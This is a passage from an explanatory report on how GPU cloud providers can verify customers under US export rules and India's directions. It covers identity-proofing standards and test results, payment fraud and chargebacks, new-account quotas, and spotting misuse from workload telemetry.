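The calculation includes linked data centres, so a provider cannot avoid the limit simply by spreading the work over several buildings. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centres as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The firm suggests that operators consider separating the computing that serves covered companies from the rest.

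#### What the provider must find out

Whether a company is a covered customer depends on where it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, which a passport doesn't show. A Singapore subsidiary with only Singaporean directors is covered if its ultimate parent is headquartered in Beijing, but a Californian company isn't covered just because a Chinese citizen works for it. For export controls, Hong Kong counts as part of China.

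The required due diligence is broader than the test. BIS expects data centres and chip exporters to look for any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in D:5 countries or Macau. A Chinese investor with a 15% stake in a Singapore company would not normally make that company covered, but the provider should know about the investor because the stake might be the first visible sign that the company's real decisions are made elsewhere.

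The licence requirement depends on "knowledge", which the export regulations define to include awareness of a high probability as well as certainty. BIS can infer knowledge when a company deliberately ignores facts or avoids learning them. This reduces a provider's incentive to avoid questions whose answers might create a duty. For example, a provider that rents 1,000 GPUs to a new Singapore company without asking who owns it may have trouble claiming ignorance later.

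The standard is still more lenient toward a deceived provider than the SDN rules are. If a front company supplies convincing false records and the provider checks them properly, the provider may not know about the Chinese company behind it. A provider therefore has good reason to keep a record of what it asked and why it believed the answers. The standard also lets a well-prepared evader get around the rule without the provider breaking it.

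There is an exception for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for an online shop or posts for a social network. According to TechPowerUp, a system that generates text, images, video or code does not qualify. The limits of this exception will be hard to enforce, because the same GPUs can run both kinds of system and providers typically can't inspect a customer's code or data. A Chinese retailer could honestly describe its recommender system when it signs the contract, then train a language model on the same GPUs six months later. The provider would probably have to rely on contract terms and what it can infer from usage patterns.

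In the following examples, the customer is on neither the SDN list nor the Entity List, and the provider knows the facts given and has no other covered customers. A thousand H100s have a combined TPP of 15.8 million.

| Customer | Location of the GPUs | Licence needed under the remote-access rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing AI company, 1,000 H100s | Japan | Yes |
| Singapore subsidiary of that company, 1,000 H100s | Japan | Yes, because of its ultimate parent |
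| Beijing AI company, 500 H100s | Japan | Probably not |
| Singapore company with a 15% Chinese investor, 1,000 H100s | Japan | Normally no, but the provider should look into the investor |
| Beijing retailer, 1,000 H100s for product recommendations | Japan | No, because of the exception |
| Beijing AI company, 1,000 H100s | Texas | No |

#### Existing customers and the first reactions

Data centres that already served covered companies above the limit have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. Applying by then is not enough. A data centre that continues without a licence will "face future export restrictions", a serious threat to a business that needs new GPUs every year or two. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January, which leaves it less than a month to make any changes before the deadline.

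The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who the data centre's customers are. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, reports that companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports. An American cloud company can therefore expand in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian neocloud.

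Commercial pressure came before enforcement. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) cites reports that Nvidia told manufacturers to halt AI server shipments to the four Southeast Asian countries, that banks suspended some loans, and that data centres with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips. A provider that needs bank loans or Nvidia hardware may have to answer questions about its customers before BIS asks any.

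It is uncertain how strictly the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will apply the rule. Its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by TechSpot, took this as a sign that Commerce had resisted publishing it. If McGuire is right, BIS now has to interpret the rule and handle licensing under it, although its own department did not want it.

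### Renting inside the United States

The rule applies to data centres "wherever located", but only when somebody exports, re-exports or transfers chips within a foreign country. A company that buys GPUs in Texas and installs them there does none of these things. Nanos and colleagues confirm that Chinese companies may still lawfully build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. The same reasoning applies to renting GPUs from an American provider in Texas, unless a sanction or other restriction covers the customer.

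This looks odd for a rule meant to keep computing power from Chinese companies. One argument for it is that American authorities can search, subpoena or shut down a data centre in Texas much more easily than one in Malaysia. But to do that they need to know whom to investigate, and the proposed rule requiring providers to identify foreign customers is not in force.

Congress may change this. The Remote Access Security Act would bring remote access explicitly within the export-control law, so that BIS could regulate the renting of chips even when no chip moves. The House of Representatives passed it by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026, according to Li's *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*. In *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, Patel, Doug and colleagues (12 November 2026) thought that the Act or something similar would probably move forward. Nanos and colleagues still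 described it as forthcoming on 4 December.

The bill was therefore not yet law in early December. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again. Even if it passes, BIS would probably need to write rules before most providers had any new duties.

### India's rule for every customer

India already requires cloud providers to identify their customers. Its national cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, issued directions in April 2022 that cover data centres, cloud providers, companies that rent out virtual servers, and providers of virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location. These businesses must record each customer's validated name, address and contact number, the dates of hire, the IP addresses involved, the customer's purpose and its "ownership pattern", and keep this information for at least five years after the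 customer leaves.

The directions apply to Indian and foreign customers alike, so a fraudster gains nothing by claiming to be a local, which could have helped Ho under the American proposal. They also have no minimum size, so a provider doesn't have to calculate TPP before deciding whether to ask who owns a company. The directions probably help explain why AWS's sign-up instructions mention further verification only for accounts in India.

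India's rules require a student renting one small server to give up more privacy than most American providers would demand. Several VPN companies, including ExpressVPN, removed their servers from India instead of keeping the records. This somewhat supports the American industry's warning that identification rules drive business abroad, but GPU providers would have much less reason to leave a large market over the same paperwork because they don't sell anonymity, as VPN companies do.

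The Indian directions require a "validated" name but leave the provider to decide how to validate it. Two providers can therefore both claim to comply, even if one compares the customer's face with a passport and the other only sends a code to a phone.

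## Checking that an applicant is a real person and the right one

To validate a customer's name, a provider has to check whether the person exists, whether the evidence is genuine, and whether the applicant is that person. A fraudster can pass the first two checks and fail only the last. For example, Ho signed up as Merrill, who was a real person, and some of the documents Ho sent AWS were genuine but belonged to someone else.

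The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) builds its identity standard, *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025), around nearly the same questions. It calls the steps resolution (picking out one real person), validation (confirming that the evidence is genuine and the details on it are accurate) and verification (confirming that the applicant is the rightful owner of the evidence). NIST wrote the standard mainly for federal agencies, but a cloud provider can follow it voluntarily. It covers only people, so a provider needs other methods to check a company.

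### Weak, medium and strong checking

The standard grades evidence by how carefully the issuer checked the holder and how hard the evidence is to copy. A mobile phone account can count as "fair" evidence. A driving licence is usually "strong", because a publicly accountable office issues it under written rules and it carries a photograph. A passport with a chip can be "superior", because the issuing government cryptographically signs the data on the chip and a computer can check the signature.

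Three identity assurance levels build on these grades:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | One piece, fair or better | One superior piece, two strong pieces, or one strong and one fair | Same as level 2 |
| Proof that the applicant owns it | A code, a small test payment, a login or a face comparison | Similar methods with stricter rules, for every piece if the check is online | A comparison of the face or another physical trait with the strongest piece |
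| Setting | Online or in person | Online or in person | In person, or at a supervised kiosk |
| Main threats | Automated sign-ups, synthetic identities, leaked personal details | Simple forgeries, stolen documents, targeted attacks | Advanced forgery and deception |

At every level, the provider must collect a government identifier, such as a passport or Social Security number, and check it against a reliable record. Outside India, AWS's published sign-up steps don't require one, so they fall short of even level 1. The law allows this, and it is reasonable for a customer who rents one small server, but it is a poor basis for giving a new customer millions of dollars of computing on credit.

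Level 2 is probably the most a provider selling online can ask of ordinary customers. Level 3 requires applicants to travel to an office or a kiosk, which might be reasonable before a contract worth tens of millions of dollars but would drive away almost everyone else.

### Codes, letters and logins

A correct code is no evidence for the name on the form if the applicant supplied the email address or phone number it was sent to. Temoshok and colleagues accept a phone code as proof of identity only if the provider has first confirmed that the number belongs to that person. They do not accept emailed codes as proof of identity.

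They do accept a code sent by post, even at level 2, if an authoritative record confirms the postal address. PURPLEURCHIN opened several GitHub accounts a minute and could hardly have collected a letter for each one. But a customer who wants a GPU the same day won't wait for a letter, and a relative can intercept it.

A provider can check how long an applicant's email address or phone number has existed, and whether the number has recently moved to a different phone. The Gmail account that Ho created in Merrill's name might have looked suspiciously new. An honest start-up's email account is new too, so newness is a better reason to ask more questions than to refuse the applicant.

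The applicant can also log in to an existing account, such as an online bank account, which lets the provider rely on the bank's earlier identity check. This would not have stopped Ho, because he had taken over Merrill's American Express account.

### Looking the applicant up in records

A lookup compares the name, date of birth and identity number on the form with records in a database. The best source is the office that issued the number, such as a state's motor vehicle department. Many companies instead use a credit bureau, which collects lenders' reports about borrowers.

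A stolen identity passes checks because all the details on the form are true. Asking for more facts doesn't help much, since the thief may know those too. Temoshok and colleagues therefore forbid verifying identity with questions about an applicant's past, and they do not accept knowledge of a Social Security number as evidence that the applicant is its holder. A provider should also avoid telling a failed applicant which detail was wrong, because a thief could use that information to correct a stolen record.

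A synthetic identity doesn't match any real person, but it may still have a record. Lenders used to disagree about what counted as synthetic, which made the problem hard to measure. The Federal Reserve's *Synthetic Identity Fraud Defined* describes how 12 fraud experts agreed in 2020 and 2021 to define synthetic identity fraud as combining personal information to fabricate a person or entity for dishonest gain. The word "entity" extends the definition to invented companies.

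The Federal Reserve's *Synthetic Identity Fraud Definition* separates primary elements, such as a name, date of birth and Social Security number, from supplemental ones, such as an address, email account, phone number or device. The primary elements together usually identify one person, while the supplemental ones can make an identity more believable but can't establish it. Everything AWS confirms at sign-up is supplemental, except the payment card.

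Applying for credit under a synthetic identity can establish a file at a credit bureau, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Fed White Paper Examines Synthetic ID Fraud* (2019). A company that later looks up the applicant may take the file as confirmation that the person is real, although it shows only that somebody has used those details before.

Lenders often mistake fraud under a fabricated identity for ordinary bad debt because there is no victim to complain. Security Magazine's *Defining synthetic identity fraud once and for all* reports a study of one credit portfolio in which 6.1% of the written-off debts came from fabricated identities and about 21% of the defaulting customers had manipulated their identity in some way. Both figures cover only customers who didn't pay, so the shares among all applicants would be much lower. A cloud provider that records every unpaid GPU bill as a credit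 loss is likely to make the same mistake.

Checking with the office that issued the number is a better defence, because an invented name will not match the record for a real number. The Social Security Administration's *electronic Consent Based Social Security Number Verification (eCBSV) Service* does this for a fee. In 2018, Congress ordered the agency to provide it. CDIA, a trade association for credit bureaus, quotes a finding in the law that synthetic fraud disproportionately affects minors and recent immigrants, probably because they have little credit history to contradict a false name.

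Global HR's *Consent Based SSN Verifications* describes a similar Social Security service that returns "yes" or "no" and flags holders who have died, but does not verify identity. A thief with a complete stolen identity would get a "yes", so checking with the issuer is fairly good at catching invented people but almost useless against someone using a real person's details.

Cloud providers also have less access to these records than banks do. Congress opened the electronic service to financial institutions and companies acting for them, so a cloud provider probably can't use it for ordinary sign-ups. The service also wouldn't help check applicants who have no US number, such as a student in Seoul. A provider that sells worldwide needs a separate source for each country, and in some countries it may not find one.

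### Inspecting the document

Document-checking software examines a photograph of an ID card or passport for signs of forgery and compares the printed details with the barcode or machine-readable strip. Temoshok and colleagues require it to accept no more than 10% of fakes and reject no more than 10% of genuine documents. The limits are this loose because of how the software performed in trials by the US Department of Homeland Security.

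In the first trials, 12 systems checked 1,000 genuine state identity cards and 1,000 fakes, using several kinds of phone. Performance varied by phone and by the state that issued the card, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment*. DHS recommended choosing systems with error rates below 10%, and NIST adopted that figure. DHS withheld the detailed results to avoid helping fraudsters, but its official Arun Vemury called the error rates "quite large", as Biometric Update's *Remote selfie verification challenges raise questions about US fraud reduction plans* reports.

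DHS ran a second series of tests between July 2025 and January 2026 and released more information. Seven systems took the document test, which used fakes supplied through a DHS forensic laboratory. Five accepted too many fakes to meet the DHS minimum standard, and four refused too many genuine cards (Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*). One system refused more than 97% of genuine cards and still accepted more than 10% of fakes, so its acceptance rate was more than three times as high for fakes as for genuine cards.

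The two best systems tended to make opposite errors. Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners* reports that Microblink's software accepted 0.88% of fakes and refused 3.15% of genuine cards, while Incode's accepted 13.79% of fakes and refused 0.6% of genuine cards. A provider that judged them by customer complaints would choose Incode, although it accepted about 16 times as many fakes.

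Biometric Update mentions cards from Maryland and California in the test sample, while Microblink's *Separating Signal from Noise* (2026) reports more than 2,000 documents from 24 states. Both describe American cards, so a cloud provider can't tell from either how the software would handle an Indonesian identity card.

#### Generated documents

Fraudsters no longer need much skill to forge an identity document. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of research on these forgeries, lists cases in which AI-generated documents passed automated KYC checks. One seller pleaded guilty after selling more than 10,000 such documents worldwide.

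*Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* (Vinogradov, 2026) is more reassuring. Vinogradov had publicly available image models generate identity documents and inspected the results as a forensic examiner would. The models imitated the general look of a document but not the physical traces of how a real one is made, such as the texture of laser engraving or the glitter of iridescent ink. Vinogradov also suspects that underground sellers rely mostly on templates and ordinary image editing, and use AI as an aid.

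These findings are compatible, because Vinogradov asked whether a fake would survive expert inspection, while most sign-ups are checked only by software that works from a phone photograph. The photograph may not show the ink's texture, and the DHS results suggest that many systems miss fakes a specialist would catch. Vinogradov's study was also qualitative and covered models available by the end of 2025, and newer models may do better.

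Providers would be safer relying less on pictures of identity documents. They can check the government's digital signature on a passport's chip, which even a very good image of the passport does not reproduce. For a card without a chip, the provider can sometimes ask the issuing office whether the details match its records. Neither method shows whether the person holding the document is its owner.

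### Matching a face to the document

Face-matching software compares a selfie with the photograph on the document. Temoshok and colleagues allow it to match the wrong person at most once in 10,000 comparisons and to fail to match the right person at most once in 100. These limits are far stricter than those for document checks, and good software can meet them.

In the first DHS trials, nine of 16 systems matched the right person more than 99% of the time, while the worst matched nobody. More than half of the errors arose while the software was extracting the face from the document. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* reports that the 2025 test had 16 vendors and 1,632 volunteers. Ten systems met all the minimum standards and five met the stricter goals, but three failed to match more than half of the genuine pairs (Biometric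 Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*).

Random impostors are easy to detect because they often differ from the victim in age or sex. When impostor and victim were demographically similar, the median system in 2025 made 11 times as many false matches as it did with random impostors. If a system that just met NIST's limit got worse by the same factor, it would accept about one such impostor in 900. The better systems remained accurate. Shufti, one of the five leaders, reported 50 false matches in 250,000 of these comparisons, or one in 5,000.

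Even a perfect face match proves identity only if the document is genuine. If a forged licence carries the impostor's own photograph, the faces will match, and the provider then depends entirely on the document check, which is the least reliable part of the process. A face match also doesn't stop an evader who has a willing company director take the check.

A provider can also use face matching to find one person using several names, by comparing a new applicant's face with those of all its existing and suspended customers. This would have suited the Parks case better, because it might have connected Parks's new accounts to the ones the provider had just suspended for fraud, provided that he had to show his own face each time. Temoshok and colleagues permit such searches after a privacy assessment, if no more than one in 1,000 wrongly finds a match. An employee must review any match before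 the provider refuses an applicant, partly because the applicant could be a customer's twin.

### Testing for a live person

A thief could hold up a photograph of the victim, so providers add a liveness test. Passive tests analyse an ordinary selfie or video, while active tests require the applicant to do something, such as blink or turn their head. Under the NIST limit, fewer than 7% of impostor attacks may succeed.

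The first DHS trials used 660 volunteers and more than 1,200 attacks. Four of the 21 systems stopped every attack. Against printed photographs and screens, the median error rate was 2%, but one system's was 88%. In the active tests, the median system accepted 85% of honest people, and error rates were 9% for people aged 18 to 45 and 20% for older people. The median passive system accepted every honest person.

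Biometric Update reports that in the 2025 series, software from the company Identy stopped every attack but refused 6% of genuine users. The software met three of the four DHS goals, and none of the other 17 systems met more than one.

Systems that check whether a selfie shows a live person refuse honest applicants more often outside a well-lit test room. Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, photographed 634 volunteers on three models of phone and ran the images through nine commercial passive systems. The vendors had set their systems to refuse 1% of genuine users, and the study's benchmark was a refusal rate below 3% on every phone. Seven systems met it in office lighting with a staff member guiding the volunteer, four when an app took the selfie automatically, and one in near darkness.

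One vendor's system refused no genuine users in office light, but in low light it refused 66% of those on an iPhone 14 and 4% of those on a Samsung Galaxy S22. A customer signing up at home at night could fail because of their phone. The study did not test attacks, but Howard and colleagues warn that complaints about refusals may push companies to loosen the settings, which would make attacks easier even in good light.

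#### Video fed into the check

Liveness tests mainly check for something false in front of the camera. In an injection attack, the false video enters between the camera and the software that examines it, so there may be no mask or screen to detect. Temoshok and colleagues consider every kind of remote identity check vulnerable to injection attacks in some way. They require technical controls to confirm that a real camera produced the images, and analysis of the images for signs of forgery. They acknowledge that liveness tests can't catch every case.

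*Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (2026) cites earlier research in which an animated face made from a single photograph got past commercial liveness systems. The paper explores whether a phone's motion sensors could provide extra evidence, though it tested stand-ins for injection attacks rather than the full range of real ones. It also notes that a European standard for identity checks now requires independent testing of injection detection. A cloud provider should ask its vendor for the injection test results separately, because a perfect score against printed photographs and masks doesn't show how the software handles injected video.

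Asking applicants to make randomly chosen gestures during a live check helps somewhat in detecting real-time face swaps. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026) tested this in 108 live sessions, some genuine and some using face swaps. The gestures improved detection overall, but the benefit varied with the gesture and the attack, and some gestures gave little or none. Sessions with face swaps also took longer to satisfy the test, and a provider could measure that delay as another signal. With so few sessions, the results suggest that the method is worth pursuing but are weaker evidence of how well it would work at scale.

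#### A supervised video call

On a supervised video call, a trained employee watches the applicant present the document and compares its photo with the applicant's face. The employee can ask an unexpected question or notice that someone off-screen is coaching the applicant, which automated selfie checks are not designed to do. Temoshok and colleagues require the applicant to stay in view throughout and the employee to make random requests, such as asking the applicant to move an object in front of their face.

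The employee still can't feel the document or be sure the video is real. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* mentions a widely reported case in which someone authorised a $25 million transfer after a video call with a deepfake of a chief financial officer. NIST does not accept a call to the applicant's own device at level 3, and requires safeguards against employees who collude with applicants.

A call makes the most sense when a new customer asks for a lot of capacity. An employee's time costs little compared with a six-figure GPU bill, and the employee can also ask what the customer wants the GPUs for. For someone renting one GPU for an hour, the call could cost more than the provider earns from the rental.

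### What the checks cost honest applicants

The best evidence on wrongful refusals comes from *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024), conducted with the US General Services Administration. In the study, 3,991 people across the United States photographed their identity cards and faces on their own phones, and each tried five commercial products. The researchers counted refusals at every stage, from a blurred photograph to a failed liveness test.

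Of the five products, the best refused 10.5% of genuine people, three refused between 14% and 16%, and one refused 53.1%. One product refused Black participants and people with darker skin significantly more often than its average, and another refused Asian American and Pacific Islander participants less often. The best product showed no significant differences between groups.

These rates are much higher than those of the best systems in the DHS trials because an honest applicant has to pass every step, with whatever phone and lighting they have. Even a product that exactly met NIST's error limits for document and face checks could refuse about 11% of genuine applicants before the liveness test, if the errors were independent. The true rates may be higher still, since Fatima and colleagues excluded people who gave up partway. They did not measure how many frauds the products caught, so the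 product with the fewest refusals was not necessarily the best to buy.

A provider that refuses one honest student in ten will lose customers unless it offers another way to prove identity. Temoshok and colleagues require a process for complaints and recommend a trained "trusted referee", who can consider other evidence when the automated check fails. They also want face-matching error rates for any demographic group to be no more than 25% worse than for the whole population. Referees can make mistakes too, and fraudsters can ask for one, so a referee's review needs about as much care as the main check.

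Some people can't start the process. Temoshok and colleagues mention people who are homeless, have no bank account, have lost their documents in a disaster or have limited access to computing devices. Few of them may be trying to rent GPUs, but the list also includes people with disabilities, people with little credit history and victims of identity theft. A victim of identity theft may fail a fraud check because of what a thief did in their name. A cloud provider's ID requirements also exclude honest customers from countries whose documents its software doesn't recognise.

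Everyone who passes an identity check has to trust the provider with their data. A bank can cancel a stolen card, but people can't change their faces if their selfie videos are stolen. Other companies also use passport scans and selfie videos to check identity, so a break-in at one provider that stores them could lead to false accounts at several others.

The simplest protection is to delete the images. The General Services Administration study required vendors to erase participants' data within 24 hours. A provider can still record which document it checked, who issued it, how it did the check and the result, which is roughly what NIST requires.

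A provider that deletes all face data can't recognise a suspended customer who returns under another name. One compromise is to keep face data only for accounts closed for fraud, for a limited and published period. This leaves far less data for a break-in to expose, but the provider will still hold the face data of anyone it wrongly accused.

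## Checking the payment, limiting new accounts and watching their use

A suspended customer who comes back under a new name may still use the same bank card or laptop. Card and device details are easier to compare across accounts than faces, and storing them intrudes less on honest customers. A provider can also limit how much computing any new account can use before payment, which helps even against a fraudster who has passed every identity check.

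### What happens when a stolen card pays

When a customer enters a card number, the provider asks the bank that issued the card to authorise a charge. The bank confirms that the card is open and has enough credit, then sets aside the money, which usually reaches the provider a few days later. The bank also runs its own fraud checks, but it can approve a charge without knowing who entered the card number.

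The real cardholder may notice the charge within minutes if their banking app sends alerts, or weeks later on a statement. Once they report it, the bank refunds them and takes the money back from the provider through the card network. This reversal is called a chargeback, and the bank usually has about four months from the payment to start one.

The provider normally bears the loss when an online payment is fraudulent. It loses the revenue, pays a chargeback fee and can't recover the GPU hours. Card networks also penalise merchants with too many chargebacks and can stop them taking cards, so even small frauds matter to a neocloud that sells mostly by card.

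A stolen card that works can cost a provider more than one that is declined. A customer running eight GPUs at $3 an hour each reaches a $100 billing threshold in just over four hours. The provider can stop the machines at that point if the bank refuses the charge. But if the bank approves it, the billing system records a good payment and may raise the threshold.

### What each card check proves

Address matching stops a thief who has only the card number, but not one who, like Ho, has the cardholder's address too.

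The security code, the three or four extra digits printed on the card, is a little harder to steal. Card network rules forbid merchants from keeping it after a payment, so a thief who copied a shop's customer database shouldn't have it. A thief can still get it by tricking the cardholder into typing their details into a fake website.

Bank confirmation is much stronger. The bank asks the cardholder to approve the payment in its app or enter a code, so a thief needs the victim's phone or bank login as well as the card. Ho might still have passed this check, because he controlled Merrill's online card account and received its emails. If the bank confirms a fraudulent payment, it usually bears the loss instead of the provider.

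Cloud billing weakens that protection. A customer may confirm the card only once, at sign-up, when nobody knows how much the provider will charge weeks later. The bank may not accept liability for the later charges. A provider should find out which of its charges the protection covers, and could ask for a new confirmation when a bill rises sharply.

Many providers also refuse prepaid cards, which they can usually recognise from the first digits of the card number. In some countries people can buy these cards with cash without proving who they are. Refusing them makes it more likely that a bank once checked the cardholder's identity, but it excludes honest people without bank accounts and does not stop people from using stolen credit cards.

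Virtual cards blur this distinction. An app generates each one with its own number, spending limit and lifespan, and to a merchant it often looks like an ordinary card. Microsoft (2025) reports in its *Digital Defense Report 2025* that its sales on single-use cards had reached as much as 3.5 times their November 2023 level by mid-2025. Many of these buyers are honest people protecting themselves from theft, so refusing all virtual cards would be a mistake. But a successful one-dollar hold on a single-use card is little evidence that the card will cover next month's bill. Microsoft recommends small validation charges or prepayment for high-risk customers, and a backup payment method for larger purchases.

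### How much a new account can cost

The most a provider can lose on a new account that never pays is roughly:

**loss = GPUs allowed × hourly price × hours before suspension**

EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) puts the mid-October price of an H100 at $2.74 an hour in neocloud transactions and a median of $3.53 in advertisements. At $3 an hour, a thief who runs eight H100s for 48 hours costs the provider $1,152, and one who runs 256 for the same time costs it $36,864.

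Newer chips raise these figures. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts the rental price of Nvidia's B200 at $9.52 an hour in late November. At that price, renting 256 of them for 48 hours would cost about $117,000. A provider that sets its quota as a number of GPUs can therefore triple its possible loss by upgrading its hardware, which a quota in dollars per hour avoids.

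The rental price is a fair measure of the loss when GPUs are scarce, as they were early this year. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), on-demand capacity had sold out for every type of GPU.

The number of hours is the hardest part to predict. Two days is plausible if the first charge fails over a weekend. But if a stolen card keeps working until its owner reads a monthly statement, the thief may have 30 days. Renting eight H100s for that long would cost $17,280, and renting 256 would cost $552,960.

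One person can also open several accounts. Thirty-two accounts with eight GPUs each can use as many GPUs as one account with 256, so a low quota protects the provider only if it can tell that the accounts belong to the same person.

### Lower quotas, payment in advance or faster detection

A provider can reduce any of the terms it controls or require the customer to pay before use begins. The table applies each change to an account with eight H100s at $3 an hour.

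| Change | Most the provider can lose | Cost to an honest start-up |
|---|---|---|
| None: suspension after 48 hours | $1,152 | None |
| Quota of one GPU | $144 | Can't run work that needs a full server |
| Suspension after six hours | $144 | More risk of a wrongful suspension |
| Bank transfer in advance | Close to nothing | Cash tied up, and a wait for the transfer |

A quota of one GPU is enough to test code, but a start-up that wants to train a sizable model will soon need more. Waiting for a higher quota can be expensive when GPUs are scarce. SemiAnalysis found that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 to $2.35 an hour between October 2025 and March 2026. A start-up that had to spend those five months building a payment history would have faced a price almost 40% higher at the end.

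Payment in advance works best by bank transfer, which is hard to reverse. If the customer prepays with a stolen card, the provider can still face a chargeback months after the customer has used the GPUs. But a start-up that prepays for a month of eight H100s must find $17,280 before it has any results. It may also lose its balance if the provider goes bankrupt, which is a real risk with a young neocloud.

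Some customers already pay in advance to guarantee access to GPUs. AWS sells Capacity Blocks, which reserve GPUs for a fixed period. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025) lists a server of eight H100s at $47.757 an hour, so a customer would pay about $2,300 in advance for 48 hours. That is about twice the price in the table.

Faster detection does not harm honest customers unless the provider flags them by mistake, and it lets the provider offer larger quotas. Suppose a provider will risk $500 on each new account. If it takes 24 hours to stop a fraud, it can allow six H100s at $3 an hour each. If it takes six hours, it can allow 27. Spending on monitoring may therefore help start-ups more than loosening the quota rules would.

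The fairest arrangement is probably to start each new account with a few GPUs and let the customer choose how to get more, whether by prepaying, passing a closer identity check or settling a few bills. A funded start-up in a hurry can pay in advance, while a student with little money can wait until they have settled a few bills.

These measures don't stop an evader who pays on time. A front company that rented 700 H100s for a year at $3 an hour would pay about $18.4 million, and requiring prepayment would only make it pay sooner. A low starting quota might delay the company by a few months. The payment may still provide a clue, such as a transfer from a company that isn't named on the account, but the provider has to look for it even when nothing has gone wrong.

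### Accounts with something in common

Returning fraudsters often reuse a card, phone, laptop or address, because getting a new one takes money or effort. A provider can compare each new account with those it has suspended and with other new ones.

Microsoft recommends that providers look for patterns in the names and addresses customers enter at sign-up. This check would have caught PURPLEURCHIN's early usernames. Microsoft also recommends measuring typing rhythm, mouse movement and click timing to distinguish people from automated programs, and checking whether an applicant is connecting through a residential proxy, a service that routes traffic through somebody's home connection and hides where it comes from.

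A match is stronger evidence of fraud when it would rarely happen by chance. Suppose one new account in 100 belongs to a returning fraudster, and half of those fraudsters reuse a device the provider has seen before. If only one honest customer in 1,000 shares such a device, an account that matches is about 83% likely to be fraudulent. If half of the fraudsters instead reuse a network address, and 5% of honest customers share one with a past fraudster, the likelihood falls to about 9%. These rates are invented, but the difference between them is realistic, since thousands of students may share one university network.

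Matches between accounts can mislead in other ways. An IT contractor may open accounts for 20 clients on one laptop, and dozens of start-ups may work at the same address. A shared device and a shared network aren't necessarily two separate pieces of evidence, because people who share a device usually share its network. A shared card is stronger evidence, but a parent company may pay for several subsidiaries. In most of these cases the provider should ask for an explanation before it suspends anyone.

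Comparing accounts at one provider won't reveal a fraudster who moves to another. Parks used two providers at the same time. Heim and colleagues note that providers already share some records with other companies to prevent fraud. Microsoft (2026) argues more broadly in its *Digital Defense Report 2026* that combining signals from different systems can reveal attacks that nobody would see in any one of them. But one provider's mistake could lock an honest customer out of several clouds at once, so a shared warning should lead to another check and not an automatic refusal.

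### What the load reveals

Once the GPUs are running, the provider can learn a lot from measurements it already takes. Heim and colleagues concluded from six interviews with providers that companies often track how busy the chips are and how machines communicate, to run the service efficiently. Providers commonly measure power use too. These measurements don't require access to the customer's code or data, and disguising the activity they record would probably slow the customer's work.

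Different kinds of work tend to produce different patterns:

| Work | GPU load | Traffic between machines | Internet traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a large model | High and fairly steady | Heavy and regular | Little once the data has arrived |
| Serving a model to users | Rises and falls with demand | Depends on the model's size | Constant exchanges with users |
| Mining | High and steady | Almost none | Small, frequent messages |

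A sudden jump to full use is weak evidence by itself, because GPUs are expensive and an honest start-up will also try to keep them busy from the first hour. Network traffic is more informative, because a customer who trains a model usually has to upload data, while a miner needs only a small program. Eight GPUs at full load with almost no data coming in are therefore worth investigating.

Most miners work through a pool, a group that combines its computing power and shares the coins. Their machines regularly report to the pool's servers, many of which have publicly known addresses. A provider can recognise those addresses without reading the messages. A customer who never connects to a known address may still be mining, because the traffic may go through an intermediary.

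Mining also doesn't prove that the customer is a fraud. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026) describes intruders who installed miners on customers' machines within about 48 hours of the disclosure of a flaw in widely used web software. To the provider, a hijacked start-up looks much like a thief who opened an account to mine. The provider should stop the miner in both cases but contact the start-up before closing its account.

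Microsoft says attackers now steal AI serving capacity. To catch people who steal computing power for AI, a provider has to rely more on payment records and links between accounts than on the workloads they run.

#### Comparing the load with the stated business

The online training business that Parks invented would have exchanged a lot of data with students in many places, mostly when they were awake. Mining produces a steady load day and night and very little traffic. A provider could have noticed the difference from usage totals alone, before Parks missed a payment.

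Heim and colleagues propose a similar process for very large AI customers. The provider asks what the customer plans to do, automatically checks the answer against the measured load, and investigates further if the result is unclear. The same process could work for any account that requests a large quota, but a small quota wouldn't justify the effort.

This could expose an evader who claims to run an online shop and then trains a large language model, but not one who truthfully says they train language models and lies only about who will get them.

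An evader can also divide the work among several accounts or providers. Heim and colleagues compare this with "structuring", in which criminals break up a bank transaction to stay below a reporting limit. They recommend that providers measure the rate of computing as well as the total. A customer who splits a model's training among three providers may stay below each provider's limit on total computing, but each can still see an unusually powerful cluster. If the customer also splits the cluster among small accounts, the provider needs to link those accounts before the rate looks unusual.

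### How well detection works

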